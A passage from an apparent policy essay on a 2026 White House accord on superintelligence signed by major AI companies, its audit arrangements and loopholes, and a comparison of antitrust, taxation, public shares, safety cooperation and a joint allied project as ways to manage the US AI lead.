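Trump refused to slow development, but on September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that at the launch the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by their boards. The White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

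More than two months after the signing, most of the Accord had yet to be carried out. On December 3 officials met the signatories and set dates. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

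The Accord barely reduces the American lead, because it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Its value depends on the audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Stricter rules for auditors would probably bring her company business, but the question is fair when AI companies choose and pay their own auditors.

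In Gan's model, a common limit on research speed reduces the chance of catastrophe more than even large safety budgets do. If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Adding the common limit would lower it to about 4 percent. The Accord does not include such a limit, although it is the most important measure in that scenario.

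### The alternatives compared

Measures that protect the lead do not necessarily reduce inequality or the political power of AI companies. The table's judgements are rough, and the estimates of speed use the Institute for Progress's rule.

| Policy | American speed | Inequality | Political power of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the leading developers | Up to 5 months lost if each becomes three | Lower profits from market power | Smaller companies, which can still lobby together |
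| Binding safety rules | Days to weeks a year | Little effect | Officials gain authority, which companies may try to capture |
| Taxes or public shares | Depends on what the state taxes | Largest reduction | Small reduction |
| Safety cooperation exempt from antitrust law | Almost no loss, unless companies agree to pause | Little effect | May rise if cooperation spreads to other matters |
| One allied project | Gain if compute matters most, loss if rivalry does | Depends on who owns the results | Moves from companies to governments |

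**Antitrust action.** If a court split every leading American developer into three equal parts, the country would lose about five months of its lead by the rule. Splitting only one developer would reduce the lead much less, because its rivals' models would still be at the frontier. Rules requiring cloud companies to treat all AI developers equally would not divide anyone's chips. They might discourage investment in new data centres, but they would address some of the market power that breaking up model developers would leave in place.

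**Taxes and public ownership.** A tax on founders' gains hardly affects how many chips a company can buy, but a tax on AI infrastructure would reduce that number. If budgets stayed the same, a 10 percent infrastructure tax would leave companies with about 9 percent less compute and cut their lead by about two weeks. The government would collect more than $70 billion a year from spending of $800 billion. Some of the construction might also move abroad.

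The state could take shares instead of cash. At Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, a 5 percent stake was worth about $88 billion. If the government shared that equally among all Americans, the poorer half would receive about $44 billion, or 1 percent of the wealth they now hold. Stakes in many AI companies would add more. They would also give the government a financial interest in the companies' success, as its 25 percent payment on chip sales to China did. Neither taxes nor shares would do much to limit political spending, since a billionaire could still easily afford a $25 million gift.

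**Safety cooperation.** Companies could test each other's models and share accident reports without slowing down much. They hold back partly because competition law makes cooperation between rivals risky. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists concerns including limits on output, division of markets and exchange of sensitive information. An agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold is the most useful form of cooperation in a race, but it also looks most like a cartel. Felstead wants Congress or the regulators to say which kinds of cooperation are legal. Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024, and Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants would need government support.

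An antitrust exemption for safety talks would have to be narrow, because companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices or agree on rules that keep out smaller competitors. Officials could reduce that risk by attending the meetings and publishing any agreements.

**A single allied project.** Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies eventually train frontier models together, in a partnership between governments and companies with strict security. Allies would join to get access to advanced chips. By the compute rule, three equal American developers that pooled their chips would gain about five months. They would also stop competing with one another, which could slow them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

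Belfield argues that such a project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. The project would end the race between American laboratories, but it would also put the most powerful models under one authority, with no competitor to turn to if that authority abused them. He expects the institutions he describes to take years or decades to build, while the lead they are meant to protect is only months long.
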